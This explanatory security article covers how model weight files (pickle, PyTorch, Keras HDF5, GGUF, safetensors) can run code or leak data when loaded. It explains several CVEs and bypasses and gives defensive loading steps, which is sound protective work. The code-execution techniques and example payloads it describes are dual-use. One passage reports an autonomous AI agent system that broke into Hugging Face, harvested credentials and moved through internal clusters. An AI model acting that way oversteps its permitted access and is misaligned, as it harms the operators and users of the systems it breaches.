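# Security of model weight files and access to training data

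## What a model file contains and how loading it can do harm

People store and share trained models as files, and loading one can run an attacker's code or expose data on the user's machine. Training data can leak to anyone with too much access to it, and a person who alters it can make the resulting model misbehave, an attack known as data poisoning.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. As Thoemmes (2024) describes in *Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning File Formats*, a program feeds the model an example, compares its output with the correct answer, works out how a small change to each number would affect the error, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Software keeps the weights in arrays called tensors. A list of numbers is a one-dimensional tensor, and a table is a two-dimensional one. A large model has hundreds of tensors or more, each with a name and a shape.

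Serialisation turns objects in a computer's memory into a file, and deserialisation rebuilds the objects from the file. According to *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026), a saved model may include the weights, the architecture (how the tensors combine to produce an output) and the optimiser state (the values a training program needs to resume where it stopped). A checkpoint is a saved state of a model, often with optimiser values as well as weights. The loader is the program or library function that reads the file and rebuilds the model.

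Model file formats differ in how much of the model they store. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) distinguish files that hold a complete model from files that hold only weights and need the model's code from somewhere else. They also distinguish formats that store code objects from formats that describe the model as data. A complete model with custom parts is hard to save without storing either code or a description so detailed that the loader treats it as code. Weights alone can be stored in a very simple file, but the person loading them still has to get the architecture code from someone.

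### From the training machine to a stranger's computer

Suppose a researcher trains a model in PyTorch, a widely used Python library, and calls its save function on the model's "state dict", a table that pairs each tensor's name with its values. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the result is a ZIP archive. One file, data.pkl, records the structure of the saved objects in pickle, Python's built-in serialisation format. A folder holds the raw numbers, and two small files record the version and the order in which the machine stores bytes.

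She then uploads the archive to a hub such as Hugging Face, which hosted over 2.1 million models when Digregorio and colleagues counted. The hub stores it in a model repository, a folder that also holds configuration, tokeniser files (the rules for cutting text into the units a model processes) and sometimes Python code. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, suspicious pickle contents and leaked passwords or keys. Digregorio and colleagues found no documented scanning at the four other hubs they examined. Other people may then convert the model to a different format and publish the copy under their own names, so several people may have handled the file between training and a user's download.

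A person who wants to use a model usually runs a few lines of code that name its repository. According to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model's documentation normally directs the user to load the model with the same library its author used to save it. The library downloads the files, which does little by itself. It then reads the configuration to find out what kind of model to build, opens the weights file, reads a header or works through a list of instructions, sets memory aside for each tensor and copies the numbers in. A malicious file can do all its damage during these steps, before anyone has used the model.

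The loader is an ordinary process with all the permissions of the account that started it, and any code that runs from the model file has the same permissions. On a laptop, that code can usually reach the user's documents, saved login keys and cloud tokens, and the office network. On a server, it can reach whatever the service account can, which may include other customers' requests and the credentials for more machines.

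Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion in which a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, gained control of the underlying node, collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Fortune (2026) later reported that the intruder was a set of OpenAI's models. The entry point was a dataset, not a model, but any server that opens strangers' files should hold as few credentials as possible.

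### How a load can run an attacker's code

Some formats contain instructions by design. A pickle file is a small program that an interpreter inside Python's pickle module executes to rebuild the saved objects. That program can import and call almost any Python function, including one that runs shell commands, so an attacker can run code of their choice on the machine that loads the file without exploiting a bug. This is called arbitrary code execution. Kellas and colleagues list what researchers have found in malicious pickle models on Hugging Face, including code that profiles the machine, code that steals credentials, and reverse shells, which give the attacker a command line on the victim's computer.

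PyTorch files have the same problem because they contain a pickle. Since version 2.6, however, PyTorch's loader by default accepts only a short list of functions and types. Older Keras files can also contain Python code. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues still found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and about 21% had no other model format.

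An attacker can use a file that holds only numbers to exploit a memory-safety bug in the loader, a fault that lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for the data. Every weights file must record how many numbers it holds, their type and where they begin. If a loader reserves space according to one figure and copies according to another, false figures in the header can make it write past the end of the reserved space. Sometimes the program just crashes, but sometimes the attacker's bytes overwrite values that determine which instruction runs next, and a skilled attacker can use this to control what the program does.

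This kind of attack takes more work than using a malicious pickle, and an exploit may work only on particular versions of a program, but it is a real possibility. CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama, a program for running language models on the user's own machine. A crafted file in the GGUF format can make Ollama read and write outside the proper area of memory. The note explains how an attacker can steal data this way and mentions full compromise of the system only as a potential consequence. PyTorch also warns that memory corruption may still be possible even with its restricted loader.

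An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged and use the code or configuration distributed with them. A repository may include Python files that the loader has to run to build the model. Configuration can also cause code to run without any Python file. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed this in three libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three passed settings from the model's metadata to a helper function that creates whatever Python object the settings name. The developers expected the settings to name a model component, but the function accepted the name of any callable, including the built-in function that executes a string as Python code.

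Two of these libraries, Uni2TS and FlexTok, load weights only from safetensors, a format that Hugging Face designed to replace pickle. With FlexTok, an attacker could put the payload in the safetensors file's own metadata. PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code, which is true of reading the tensors but not when a library then executes text stored with them. Unit 42 knew of no real attacks as of December 2025, and the developers of all three libraries have released fixes.

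Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras and in Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. Both libraries present loading as secure and describe models in JSON, a plain-text data format, yet each flaw allowed code execution during loading. The choice of format prevents one kind of attack, but the loader and the rest of the repository need to be checked separately.

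### How data can leak

A loader can expose files or memory on the machine where it runs. Keras stores weights in HDF5, a general scientific format in which a file can point to another file for some of its data. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026) reported that a malicious weights file could name any path the user had permission to read, and Keras would load the bytes there into the model's tensors. (A CVE is the public identifier of one reported vulnerability.) In July 2026 INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12480* (2026) reported that the first fix had missed a related HDF5 feature, so a crafted model could still load data from other HDF5 files.

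The attacker still has to retrieve the stolen bytes. In the Keras case, they become visible through the model's outputs, or when someone saves the model again and shares it. Someone who loads such a model on an offline laptop and then deletes it has probably lost nothing, but a service that loads strangers' models and returns results to them is badly exposed. The Hugging Face intrusion partly worked this way. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later finding that an HDF5 file made its dataset loader return local files, including secrets.

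A model file can leak a server's memory in a similar way. In the Ollama flaw that the CERT Coordination Center describes, the attacker uploads a GGUF file whose header overstates how many numbers the file contains. When Ollama converts the model to lower numerical precision, it reads past the file's data into neighbouring memory and writes the contents into a new layer of the model. The attacker can then have the server send the model to another machine. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* describes a second, very similar Ollama flaw that may expose environment variables, API keys, system prompts and users' conversations. The attacker needs access to the interface that accepts models, which requires no login in Ollama as distributed.

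A model file can also harm its author by exposing leftover data. When someone saves a small slice of a large tensor, PyTorch writes the whole block of memory behind it. In PyTorch's example, saving five values produces a file with 999. Hugging Face's *Torch shared tensors* describes a file that should take 400 bytes but takes 41 kilobytes. Both examples concern wasted space, which is often the only problem. But if the block contains rows that the author removed before publication, anyone who downloads the file can read them. Saved Python objects may also contain file paths, user names or training settings that nobody meant to share.

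Safetensors makes such accidents less likely. According to its documentation on Docs.rs, the header must account for every byte of tensor data. The rule is meant to prevent files that are valid in two formats at once, but it also keeps out stray bytes. It doesn't prevent an author from saving a tensor that should have stayed private.

The weights themselves may also contain training data. A model can memorise parts of its training text closely enough for someone to recover them, and changing the file format does not prevent this.

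### The common formats compared

Kellas and colleagues date the release of safetensors to September 2022 and GGUF to August 2023. Debian's *GGUF*, a copy of the format's specification, says that developers usually build a model in PyTorch or another framework, then convert it to GGUF for running rather than training. The table omits two dangers that apply to every row: code or configuration alongside the weights, and memorised training data.

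| Format | Usual endings | Who uses it | Can the file carry code? | Memory-safety bug in the loader | Exposure of the host's data | Leftovers from the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | .pkl, .pickle, .joblib | scikit-learn users and Python programmers generally | Yes, by design | Possible, but an attacker has no need of one | Yes, through the code it runs | Anything attached to the saved objects |
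| PyTorch | .pt, .pth, .bin | People who train and fine-tune models in PyTorch | Yes with full loading; the default since version 2.6 is restricted | Possible even with restricted loading | Yes with full loading | Whole memory blocks behind small tensors; attached objects |
| HDF5 with Keras | .h5, .weights.h5, or inside .keras | Keras and TensorFlow users | Yes in older whole-model files, which recent Keras versions restrict; no in weights-only files | Possible | Yes, through references to other files | Training settings in whole-model files |
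| GGUF | .gguf | People who run language models on their own machines | Not by design | Reported in Ollama | Yes, through such a bug | Text in the metadata |
| Safetensors | .safetensors | Hugging Face libraries; PyTorch, TensorFlow and Flax users | No | Less likely, since the header is simple | The format has no feature for it | Text in the metadata |

### Who might attack, and what they can reach

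A malicious uploader needs only an account on a hub. Digregorio and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish a model, or send one by email or cloud storage, but who cannot access the victim's machine or change its settings. Unit 42 thinks a likely lure is a modified copy of a popular model with some real or claimed improvement, since hubs host many legitimate copies of this kind from unknown authors. The uploader can reach whatever the victim's loader can reach. If a service accepts models from its users, the uploader can attack the server directly, as in the Ollama flaws.

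Some people do upload malicious model files, though it is hard to say how many. Digregorio and colleagues cite one study that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months. They also cite the security firm Protect AI, which had flagged 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. The larger figure mixes real attacks with files that merely look odd, so it is a poor measure of how often people attempt attacks.

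An attacker who steals a publisher's password or access token can exploit the publisher's reputation by replacing a file that thousands of people already use. Programs that always fetch the newest version will load the replacement automatically. The same token may also give access to private repositories that hold unreleased weights or datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that its July intruder had altered public models, but it advised users to replace their access tokens.

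An insider, such as an employee with rights on the training cluster, doesn't need a malicious file to do harm. They can copy weights and training data directly, change the data before a training run, or swap a checkpoint before the organisation publishes it. Converting every model file to safetensors would not prevent this.

A contractor's access depends on what the client shares. A labelling firm may see and edit only the examples it labels, while a consultant who fine-tunes a model may hold the full weights and the client's private records. Contractors also send back checkpoints, which clients often load inside their own networks with less suspicion than they would show a stranger's upload. If someone has broken into the contractor's machines, the intruder may have altered or replaced the checkpoint.

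## Loading pickle and PyTorch checkpoints

A pickle file is a list of instructions for the pickle machine, a small interpreter that comes with Python. Each instruction is a one-byte opcode, sometimes followed by an argument such as a number or a name. The machine runs each opcode once, in order, until it reaches STOP. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. Python's developers describe the machine in the source code of pickletools, a module for examining pickles.

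The machine keeps the objects it is working on in a stack. Most opcodes put an object on top of the stack or take objects off it. A second area, the memo, stores objects for reuse, for instance when the same list appears in two places in a model. The load returns the object that remains on the stack when the machine reaches STOP.

Pickle's limited virtual machine could do little harm without two opcodes that let it import and call Python code. GLOBAL reads from the file the names of a module and a function or class inside it, imports the module, and puts the function or class on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result on the stack. The format doesn't restrict which functions a file can name.

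Pickle needs these opcodes to save objects that it has no dedicated opcode for. As Kellas and colleagues explain, a Python class can define a `__reduce__` method that returns a function and the arguments for rebuilding the object. Python writes both into the file when someone saves the object, and calls the function when someone loads it. In a harmless model file, the function might read a tensor's values from disk. An attacker writes a class whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that runs shell commands. The attack works even if the victim has no copy of the class, because the file contains only the function's name and its arguments.

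### A six-opcode example

The pickle below prints "hello". It is 27 bytes long and uses the oldest version of the format, which consists of readable text.

```
cbuiltins
print
(Vhello
tR.
```

The letter c is the GLOBAL opcode, and the two names after it are its arguments. The table shows the machine's steps through the file, with byte positions numbered from zero and the top of the stack on the right.

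| Byte | Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c (GLOBAL) | Imports the module `builtins`, finds `print` in it and puts the function on the stack | `print` |
| 16 | ( (MARK) | Puts down a marker to show where the arguments begin | `print`, marker |
| 17 | V (UNICODE) | Puts the text "hello" on the stack | `print`, marker, "hello" |
| 24 | t (TUPLE) | Takes off everything down to the marker and puts back one group of arguments | `print`, ("hello") |
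| 25 | R (REDUCE) | Takes off the function and its arguments and **calls `print("hello")`**, then puts the return value on the stack | `None` |
| 26 | . (STOP) | Takes off the last object and ends the load | empty |

The word appears on the screen when the loader reaches byte 25, before the load has finished. `print` returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", so the program that loaded the file receives `None` instead of a model. Checking whether the loaded result is a model is too late, because the call has already run.

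The security firm SensePost traced a pickle that has the same structure and names `os.system`, which passes a command to the operating system. The command only prints a greeting, and the load returns 0, the code for a command that succeeded. *Security of Python's pickle and marshal modules* gives an example that uses the same six opcodes to list the files in the machine's root directory. An attacker could delete the files or download a program by changing only the text of the command.

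An attacker would usually prefer the victim to receive a working model. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* introduced Fickling, a tool that can examine pickles and insert code into them. The company added a print command to a pickle that held a short list, and loading the file printed the message and returned the list intact. It also built a PyTorch model that sends the files in the current directory to a remote server when someone loads it. Inserted code could also alter the model during loading according to the machine's time zone, name or network address, so the model might behave well on a test machine and badly elsewhere.

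Checking a file for REDUCE alone can miss other ways the file can run code. Trail of Bits points out that GLOBAL can have effects without any later call, because importing a module runs its top-level code. Other opcodes can create an instance of a class or change an object's attributes, and either may run the class's code.

Python's developers removed the old safety checks from pickle's loading code in version 2.3 and have not claimed since then that pickle is safe for untrusted files. They said that nobody had done a sufficient security analysis and that no use of pickle justified doing one. Python's *pickle* documentation notes that, unlike with pickle, loading untrusted JSON does not by itself allow code execution.

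Programmers can still restrict what a pickle imports. In *Security review of pickle/marshal docs*, Peters (2003) noted that Python's loading code performs every import in a single method, `find_class`. Programmers can override that method to accept only a fixed list of names, which limits the functions a file can obtain. Trail of Bits thinks attackers can almost always get around this defence. Much depends on the list, because a permitted function may be able to call other functions named in the file.

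### Inside a PyTorch file

Since version 1.6.0, PyTorch has by default saved its files as uncompressed ZIP archives, so ordinary archive software can list the contents of a .pt or .pth file without running anything in it. A typical listing looks like this:

```
checkpoint.pth
├── data.pkl
├── byteorder
├── data/
│   ├── 0
│   ├── 1
│   └── 2
└── version
```

The numbered files under data/ hold the raw tensor values and make up nearly all of a large checkpoint. They contain no opcodes. The pickle, data.pkl, holds everything else about the saved object: the tensors' names, their shapes, and which numbered file holds each one's values. The risk of code execution through pickle comes entirely from this small file, which an attacker can replace without changing any of the weights.

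If the pickle declares more values for a tensor than the raw files in the archive hold, and the loader doesn't check, an attacker may be able to exploit the mismatch as a memory-safety bug.

A listing can also show that a file is in TorchScript, PyTorch's format for saving a model together with the program that runs it. According to PyTorch's *serialization.md*, a TorchScript archive has a code/ folder with readable .py files next to data.pkl. Anyone who expected only weights should stop if that folder is present. A file that won't open as an archive may have been saved by a PyTorch version before 1.6.0 or with the ZIP format turned off, or it may be a bare pickle with a PyTorch file extension.

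PyTorch normally stores a checksum for each file in the archive. This helps detect a damaged download, but it can't show that a file is genuine, since an attacker who changes data.pkl can calculate a new checksum. A checksum warning doesn't prove there was an attack either, because PyTorch lets people save checkpoints without calculating checksums, and some archive programs then show warnings when they open the file.

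### What weights_only=True restricts

Setting `weights_only=True` in PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, replaces the ordinary pickle machine with a restricted one. The restricted machine accepts only the functions and classes needed to rebuild a state dict of plain tensors, along with simple types such as numbers and text. It cannot import anything new during the load. If someone put the "hello" example into data.pkl, the restricted machine would reject `print` at byte 0 and raise an error before reaching the call at byte 25.

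Kellas and colleagues report that PyTorch added the `weights_only` setting in version 1.13. Users had to turn it on until version 2.6, when PyTorch made it the default. A program that passes its own pickle module to `torch.load` does not get the restriction automatically, and programs can also turn it off with `weights_only=False`.

They often do so because the restriction blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues tried to download and trace the models in the 1,500 most popular pickle-only Hugging Face repositories in their survey, and succeeded for 1,426. In 219 of those (15.4%), at least one model needed a function or class outside PyTorch's default list. People downloaded these 219 repositories 79.6 million times in one month. Many of the missing functions and classes came from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers.

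Models for Flair, a text-processing library, need names outside the default list, so the library's developers turned the restriction off in its loading function. A user who follows the documentation for one popular Flair model, with over a million downloads, therefore gets full pickle loading without choosing it. Kellas and colleagues read through that model and the library's source code and found the model harmless, but few users would do the same before every load.

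When PyTorch blocks a file, the error message names the function or class responsible and lists two ways to continue. The user can load the file again with the restriction off, which the message warns can result in arbitrary code execution, or add the function or class to the permitted list. Adding it to the list is much safer, but only if it is harmless with any arguments, since the file supplies the arguments too. Adding a general-purpose function such as `eval`, which runs text as Python code, would undo the protection.

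PyTorch's `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` function reads a file's opcodes without executing them and lists the names the file needs that are not already permitted. It misses types that are created only during the load. PyTorch gives the example of NumPy's data types, which can still cause an error after a user has permitted every name on the list. An empty list therefore does not guarantee that a file will load or that it is safe.

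Two environment variables change how `torch.load` behaves across a program. Setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1 applies the weights-only restriction even where a library has turned it off. This helps with libraries like Flair, although their models may then fail to load. `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` turns the restriction off for calls that don't specify `weights_only`. Someone may have set it years ago to keep an old program working, so it is worth checking for on any server that loads models.

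### CVE-2025-32434 and later flaws

CVE-2025-32434, a vulnerability disclosed in April 2025, let an attacker run commands on a victim's machine even when the victim loaded a PyTorch checkpoint with `weights_only=True`. PyTorch's documentation had described this setting as safe, according to *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, an advisory in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected. PyTorch fixed the vulnerability in 2.6.0.

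Ji'an Zhou and Lishuo Song, two engineers at Alibaba Cloud, found that `torch.load` also accepted TorchScript archives when the setting was on. *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (Zhou and Song, 2025) describes how they then found several weaknesses in TorchScript and used them to run code. The flaw lay outside the list of permitted functions, because the setting restricted pickle's opcodes but the same loading function also accepted a second language, TorchScript. A user who had read about pickle and chosen the recommended setting had no obvious reason to suspect this.

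Ji'an Zhou also received credit for finding a flaw in the restricted machine itself, CVE-2026-24747, which PyTorch fixed in version 2.10.0. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the machine would apply the opcodes that fill in a dictionary to objects that were not dictionaries, which could corrupt memory. It also failed to check that a tensor's declared size matched the data in the archive. The advisory says only that an attacker might be able to run code this way, whereas the 2025 flaw had a working attack. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no record of anyone exploiting the newer flaw by 30 January 2026, three days after publication.

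Inga Cherny, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, made a similar report. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes a file whose pickle declares a large tensor while the archive holds only a little data. PyTorch reserves a small area of memory but produces a tensor that can read and write far beyond it. Cherny reported this in December 2025, and the PyTorch security team closed the report as out of scope on 29 January 2026. The description closely matches the size mismatch in CVE-2026-24747, which had become public two days earlier, so the two reports may concern the same fault. This is hard to settle because Cherny doesn't name the affected versions.

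TorchScript files may pose another risk. *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?*, from the newsletter Comparitech, reports a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026 in which researchers reached a memory flaw through a TorchScript file with PyTorch's safe loading setting on. They reportedly attacked a live installation of OpenSearch, a search engine that can run machine-learning models. The newsletter gives neither a CVE nor a PyTorch version, so users can't tell from it whether an update fixes the problem.

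Despite these flaws, the setting still stops the ordinary malicious pickle, which any beginner can write, so an attacker has to look for a fault in a particular version of PyTorch. But PyTorch lists limits that an update won't remove. The setting does not protect against denial of service, such as a file that exhausts the machine's memory. A file can also load correctly and still produce objects that cause damage later. PyTorch's example is a list of positions that a program uses to build a sparse tensor, which stores only its non-zero values. A program that doesn't check the positions may write outside the proper area of memory.

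The version of PyTorch therefore decides how much protection a user gets.

| PyTorch version | Restricted loading | Flaws described above | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1.13 | Not available | Every untrusted pickle can run code | Upgrade before loading anything from outside |
| 1.13 to 2.5.1 | Available, but off by default | CVE-2025-32434 and CVE-2026-24747 | Upgrade; until then, turn the setting on in every call and load only in isolation |
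| 2.6 to 2.9 | On by default | CVE-2026-24747 | Upgrade to 2.10.0 or later |
| 2.10.0 and later | On by default | Both fixed | Keep up to date, and check that no library turns the setting off |

The version numbers in the table may not be a reliable guide for PyTorch packages from Linux distributions, which may fix an old version without changing its main number. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) links to a Debian security update for the 2025 flaw. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*, which covers the later flaw, lists the PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. Anyone who installed PyTorch through the operating system should look up the exact package in the distribution's security tracker.

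### Pickle files on hubs

Pickle is still common among frequently downloaded models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month each, identifying formats by file extension. They found that 44.9% contained a pickle file and about 21% had pickle as their only model format. This was the last of ten measurements over about two years. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

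Monthly downloads suggest how exposed users may be. Repositories with only pickle files received over 400 million, while those with both pickle and safetensors files received 1.7 billion. Many users of the second group probably load the safetensors copy, so the 44.9% of popular models with pickle files overstates how often people load one. The 21% figure better reflects how many popular models are available only as pickle files. File extensions can also misidentify a file's format, and the survey excludes the many rarely downloaded repositories, where a new malicious upload would start. The shares may have changed since March 2025, though monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising when the study ended.

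Kellas and colleagues report that almost all the malicious models researchers have found on Hugging Face use pickle. They also cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads grew fivefold in a year. In *From .pth to p0wned*, the security company Rapid7 analyses in detail what three of the four .pth files that a single account had uploaded to Hugging Face did.

Two of the files, kcp.pth and ws.pth, contained a shell command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it without saving it to disk. The command tries to download the script with curl first, then with wget if curl fails. The third file, wsc.pth, checked the machine's processor type and then downloaded a Linux program from the same Hugging Face repository. That program was a remote access tool built with VShell, a framework that lets an operator run commands and transfer files on a victim's computer. It contacted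 its operator through Cloudflare Tunnel, a legitimate service that hides the location of the server behind it.

The disguises were simple. Two of the files were 495 bytes long and the third was about 1.5 kilobytes, far too small to hold a useful model, and Hugging Face was already showing a warning next to them. Rapid7 reports no victims. Attackers might have used the files to store malware for an attack that began elsewhere, since company networks often allow downloads from Hugging Face. Checking the file sizes would have been enough to reject these files, but it would not catch a payload inside a full-sized model.

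### Loading a pickle file that cannot be avoided

Sometimes the only copy of a model is a pickle file, or an old checkpoint holds work that nobody can repeat. The steps below put as few people and machines at risk as possible.

1. **Look for a different copy.** Many repositories offer the same weights in safetensors. If the author is reachable, ask for that, or at least for a state dict instead of a whole saved model. PyTorch recommends turning the restriction off for old checkpoints that contain a whole model, which is reasonable for a team's own files and dangerous for a stranger's.

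2. **Prepare a disposable machine.** It should have no network connection during the load, no stored passwords or cloud keys, and no access to shared folders. Install PyTorch 2.10.0 or later before disconnecting it. Zero Day Initiative's *CVE-2025-23298*, an account of a flaw in NVIDIA's Merlin library, also recommends isolated loading, along with checks on where a model came from and on its digital signature.

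3. **List the archive.** Check that it contains data.pkl and a data/ folder of about the expected size, and that it has no code/ folder.

4. **Read the opcodes without running them.** Extract data.pkl and run `python -m pickletools data.pkl`, which prints each opcode with its arguments. Do not confuse this with `python -m pickle data.pkl`, which loads the file and runs any code in it. Fickling can also turn a pickle into readable Python without executing it. A state dict should name functions that rebuild tensors and very little else.

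5. **Load with the restriction on.** Write `weights_only=True` in the call even where it is the default, so that the code stays safe if someone runs it with an older version. Set `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1 if another library makes the call.

6. **If PyTorch blocks a name, look it up before permitting it.** Use the `safe_globals` context manager, which permits the name for one block of code. The related function `add_safe_globals` keeps it on the list until someone clears it, so later files can use it too.

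7. **Save only the tensors.** Write them to a data-only format, copy that file off the machine and erase the machine. Other people should then use the new file, and nobody needs to open the pickle again.

Calling `torch.load` in PyTorch's fake tensor mode also shows tensor names and shapes without reading the values. This saves memory, but it still processes `data.pkl`, so it belongs after the fourth step and needs the same restriction.

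Files from scikit-learn and other libraries that use plain pickle need more caution, because the restriction in `torch.load` usually doesn't apply to them. A programmer can write a `find_class` method that permits only the classes and functions a particular model needs, and research tools such as PickleBall try to generate this list automatically. Without such a list, a malicious file can run code with all the permissions of the account that loads it, and the main protection is loading it on a disposable machine.

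Isolation does not make the resulting weights trustworthy. Code in the pickle might have changed them during the load, or the author might have trained the model to misbehave. The new file can't run pickle code on the next person's machine, but the model's behaviour still needs testing.

### Signs that a load has gone wrong

An error from the restricted loader is usually good news, since it means that PyTorch refused to continue. The name in the message helps show whether the file is suspicious. A NumPy data type probably means that the author saved some training statistics with the weights. A name from `os` or `subprocess`, or a function such as `eval` or `exec`, does not belong in a list of tensors. Python may record the functions in `os` under the name `posix` on Linux or `nt` on Windows, so those names are equally suspicious. The safe course is to keep such a file for investigation and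 not to try it again with the restriction off.

The type of the loaded object can also reveal an attack, but only after the malicious code has run. A crude payload leaves the return value of its last call on the stack, so loading the file returns `None` or the number 0 instead of the expected table of tensors.

Other signs appear outside Python. Loading a model does not normally require starting a shell, curl or wget, creating a new executable file, or reading login keys. Network traffic is harder to judge because many libraries download missing files during a load. One reason to fetch everything beforehand and disconnect the machine is that any attempt to connect then stands out. In the Rapid7 case, a defender could have looked for a download piped into a shell and for connections to a trycloudflare.com address.

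A damaged download or a model too large for the machine can cause a crash or a sudden rise in memory use, but so can a file that exploits a memory fault. It is safer to download the file again and compare the two copies before trying another load. Moving the file to a more powerful server with more credentials just to see whether it works there could expose those credentials if the file is malicious.

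A well-made payload may show none of these signs, because it can finish in a fraction of a second and return a working model. Anyone with good reason to think that code ran should disconnect the machine but keep its disk and logs, then replace every password, key and token that the account that loaded the file could reach. Deleting the model file won't remove a program that the payload has already installed, so the machine also needs a clean installation of its operating system. The user should report the file to the hub so that it can be taken down.

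## Loading Keras models stored in HDF5

HDF5 is a general-purpose format for scientific data and cannot express a program. Its groups act as folders, its datasets hold arrays of numbers, and its attributes attach small labelled values, such as a unit or a piece of text, to a group or dataset. Keras, a Python library for building neural networks, stores each weight tensor as a dataset in an HDF5 file. The danger comes from the other data Keras puts in the file and from what it does with that data when loading the model.

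A .h5 file may hold only weights or a whole model in Keras's older format. In a whole-model file, the `model_config` attribute describes the architecture in JSON. The newer .keras file is a ZIP archive that holds the description in config.json and, normally, the weights in a separate HDF5 file. *When Secure Isn’t* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025), an early version of a study of model loading, reports that Keras 3 treats the older whole-model format as legacy and warns users who save models in it. Keras still loads these files, and a great many remain in circulation.

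### How a Lambda layer carries code

A Keras model consists of layers that each transform numbers. Most layers come with the library, so the model file can describe one by its name and settings, such as "Dense" with 32 outputs. A Lambda layer applies a Python function that the developer wrote, such as a line that divides pixel values by 255. Another user's copy of Keras does not contain that function, so Keras saves the function itself in the model file.

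Keras saves it as bytecode, the compact instructions into which Python translates source code before running it. Python's marshal module turns the bytecode into a string of bytes, and Keras writes the bytes in base64, an encoding that uses only ordinary text characters, so that they fit into JSON. In the newer format, the entry looks roughly like this, with the code shortened:

```
"class_name": "Lambda",
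"config": {
  "function": {
    "class_name": "__lambda__",
    "config": {"code": "4wEAAAAA...", "defaults": null, "closure": null}
  }
}
```

The security company Corgea quotes the Keras function that reverses these steps by decoding the text, rebuilding the bytecode with marshal and wrapping the result in a new Python function. The new function doesn't run until Keras calls the layer. This usually happens before loading finishes, because Keras reconnects the layers by passing a placeholder input through them, so the victim doesn't have to ask the model for a prediction.

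OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) includes a working attack. The attacker writes a Lambda function that opens a command shell, adds it to an otherwise empty model and saves the model as .h5. The attack takes about ten lines of ordinary Keras code and requires no knowledge of HDF5 or pickle opcodes.

### The safe_mode setting and its bypasses

*Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), a note from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), identifies this problem as CVE-2024-3660. It describes how someone could add malicious code to a popular model in a Lambda layer and redistribute the altered copy. Google thought TensorFlow's documentation already covered the matter, since it warns that using an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. CERT/CC published the CVE anyway to give users a reason to upgrade to Keras 2.13 or later.

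Keras 2.13 introduced a `safe_mode` setting, which is on by default. When it is on, Keras raises an error if it finds an entry with the class name `__lambda__`, and does not rebuild the bytecode. This check is based on the assumption that the danger lies in code stored inside the file. It also applied only to .keras files, a documented limit.

An attacker can name a function already on the victim's machine instead of putting code in the file. In CVE-2025-1550, Keras would look up almost any function named in config.json and call it through a Lambda layer. The first argument had to be a tensor, and the attacker had to supply the others by name.

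JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) explains how the company's researchers got around both restrictions with `heapq.nsmallest`, a harmless function in Python's standard library. It returns the n smallest items in a list and can apply another function to each item before comparing them. The researchers supplied a tensor containing the number 1 as n, a list containing only the shell command `ls -l`, and `os.system` as the function to apply. When `heapq.nsmallest` applied `os.system` to the list's only item, the command ran. Digregorio and colleagues found a shorter method, in which the attacker lists `subprocess.run`, Python's function for starting programs, as if it were a layer.

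Version 3.9, released in March 2025, accepted functions and classes only from Keras and three related packages. CIRCL's *ghsa-48g7-3x6r-xfhp* (2025), a copy of the Keras advisory, advises anyone who can't upgrade to load only models from trusted sources and archives created with Keras. But an archive's origin is hard to check, because an attacker's script can produce one that looks the same.

The new rule was safe only if nothing in Keras's own packages was dangerous, whatever arguments a file supplied. But Keras includes `get_file`, which downloads a file from a given address and saves it in a given folder. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-8747, describes a model that calls `get_file` during loading. An attacker could use this to put their own login key in the victim's SSH folder and then log in to the machine. Digregorio and colleagues independently called an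 internal Keras function that turned off `safe_mode` during loading, then used Keras's loading function to run arbitrary code.

The developers fixed this in version 3.11.0, which checks that each imported object is a component designed for saving in a Keras model and blocks several internal functions by name. JFrog's researcher had also suggested an option to refuse every Lambda layer, which would have been simpler to reason about but would have rejected harmless models too.

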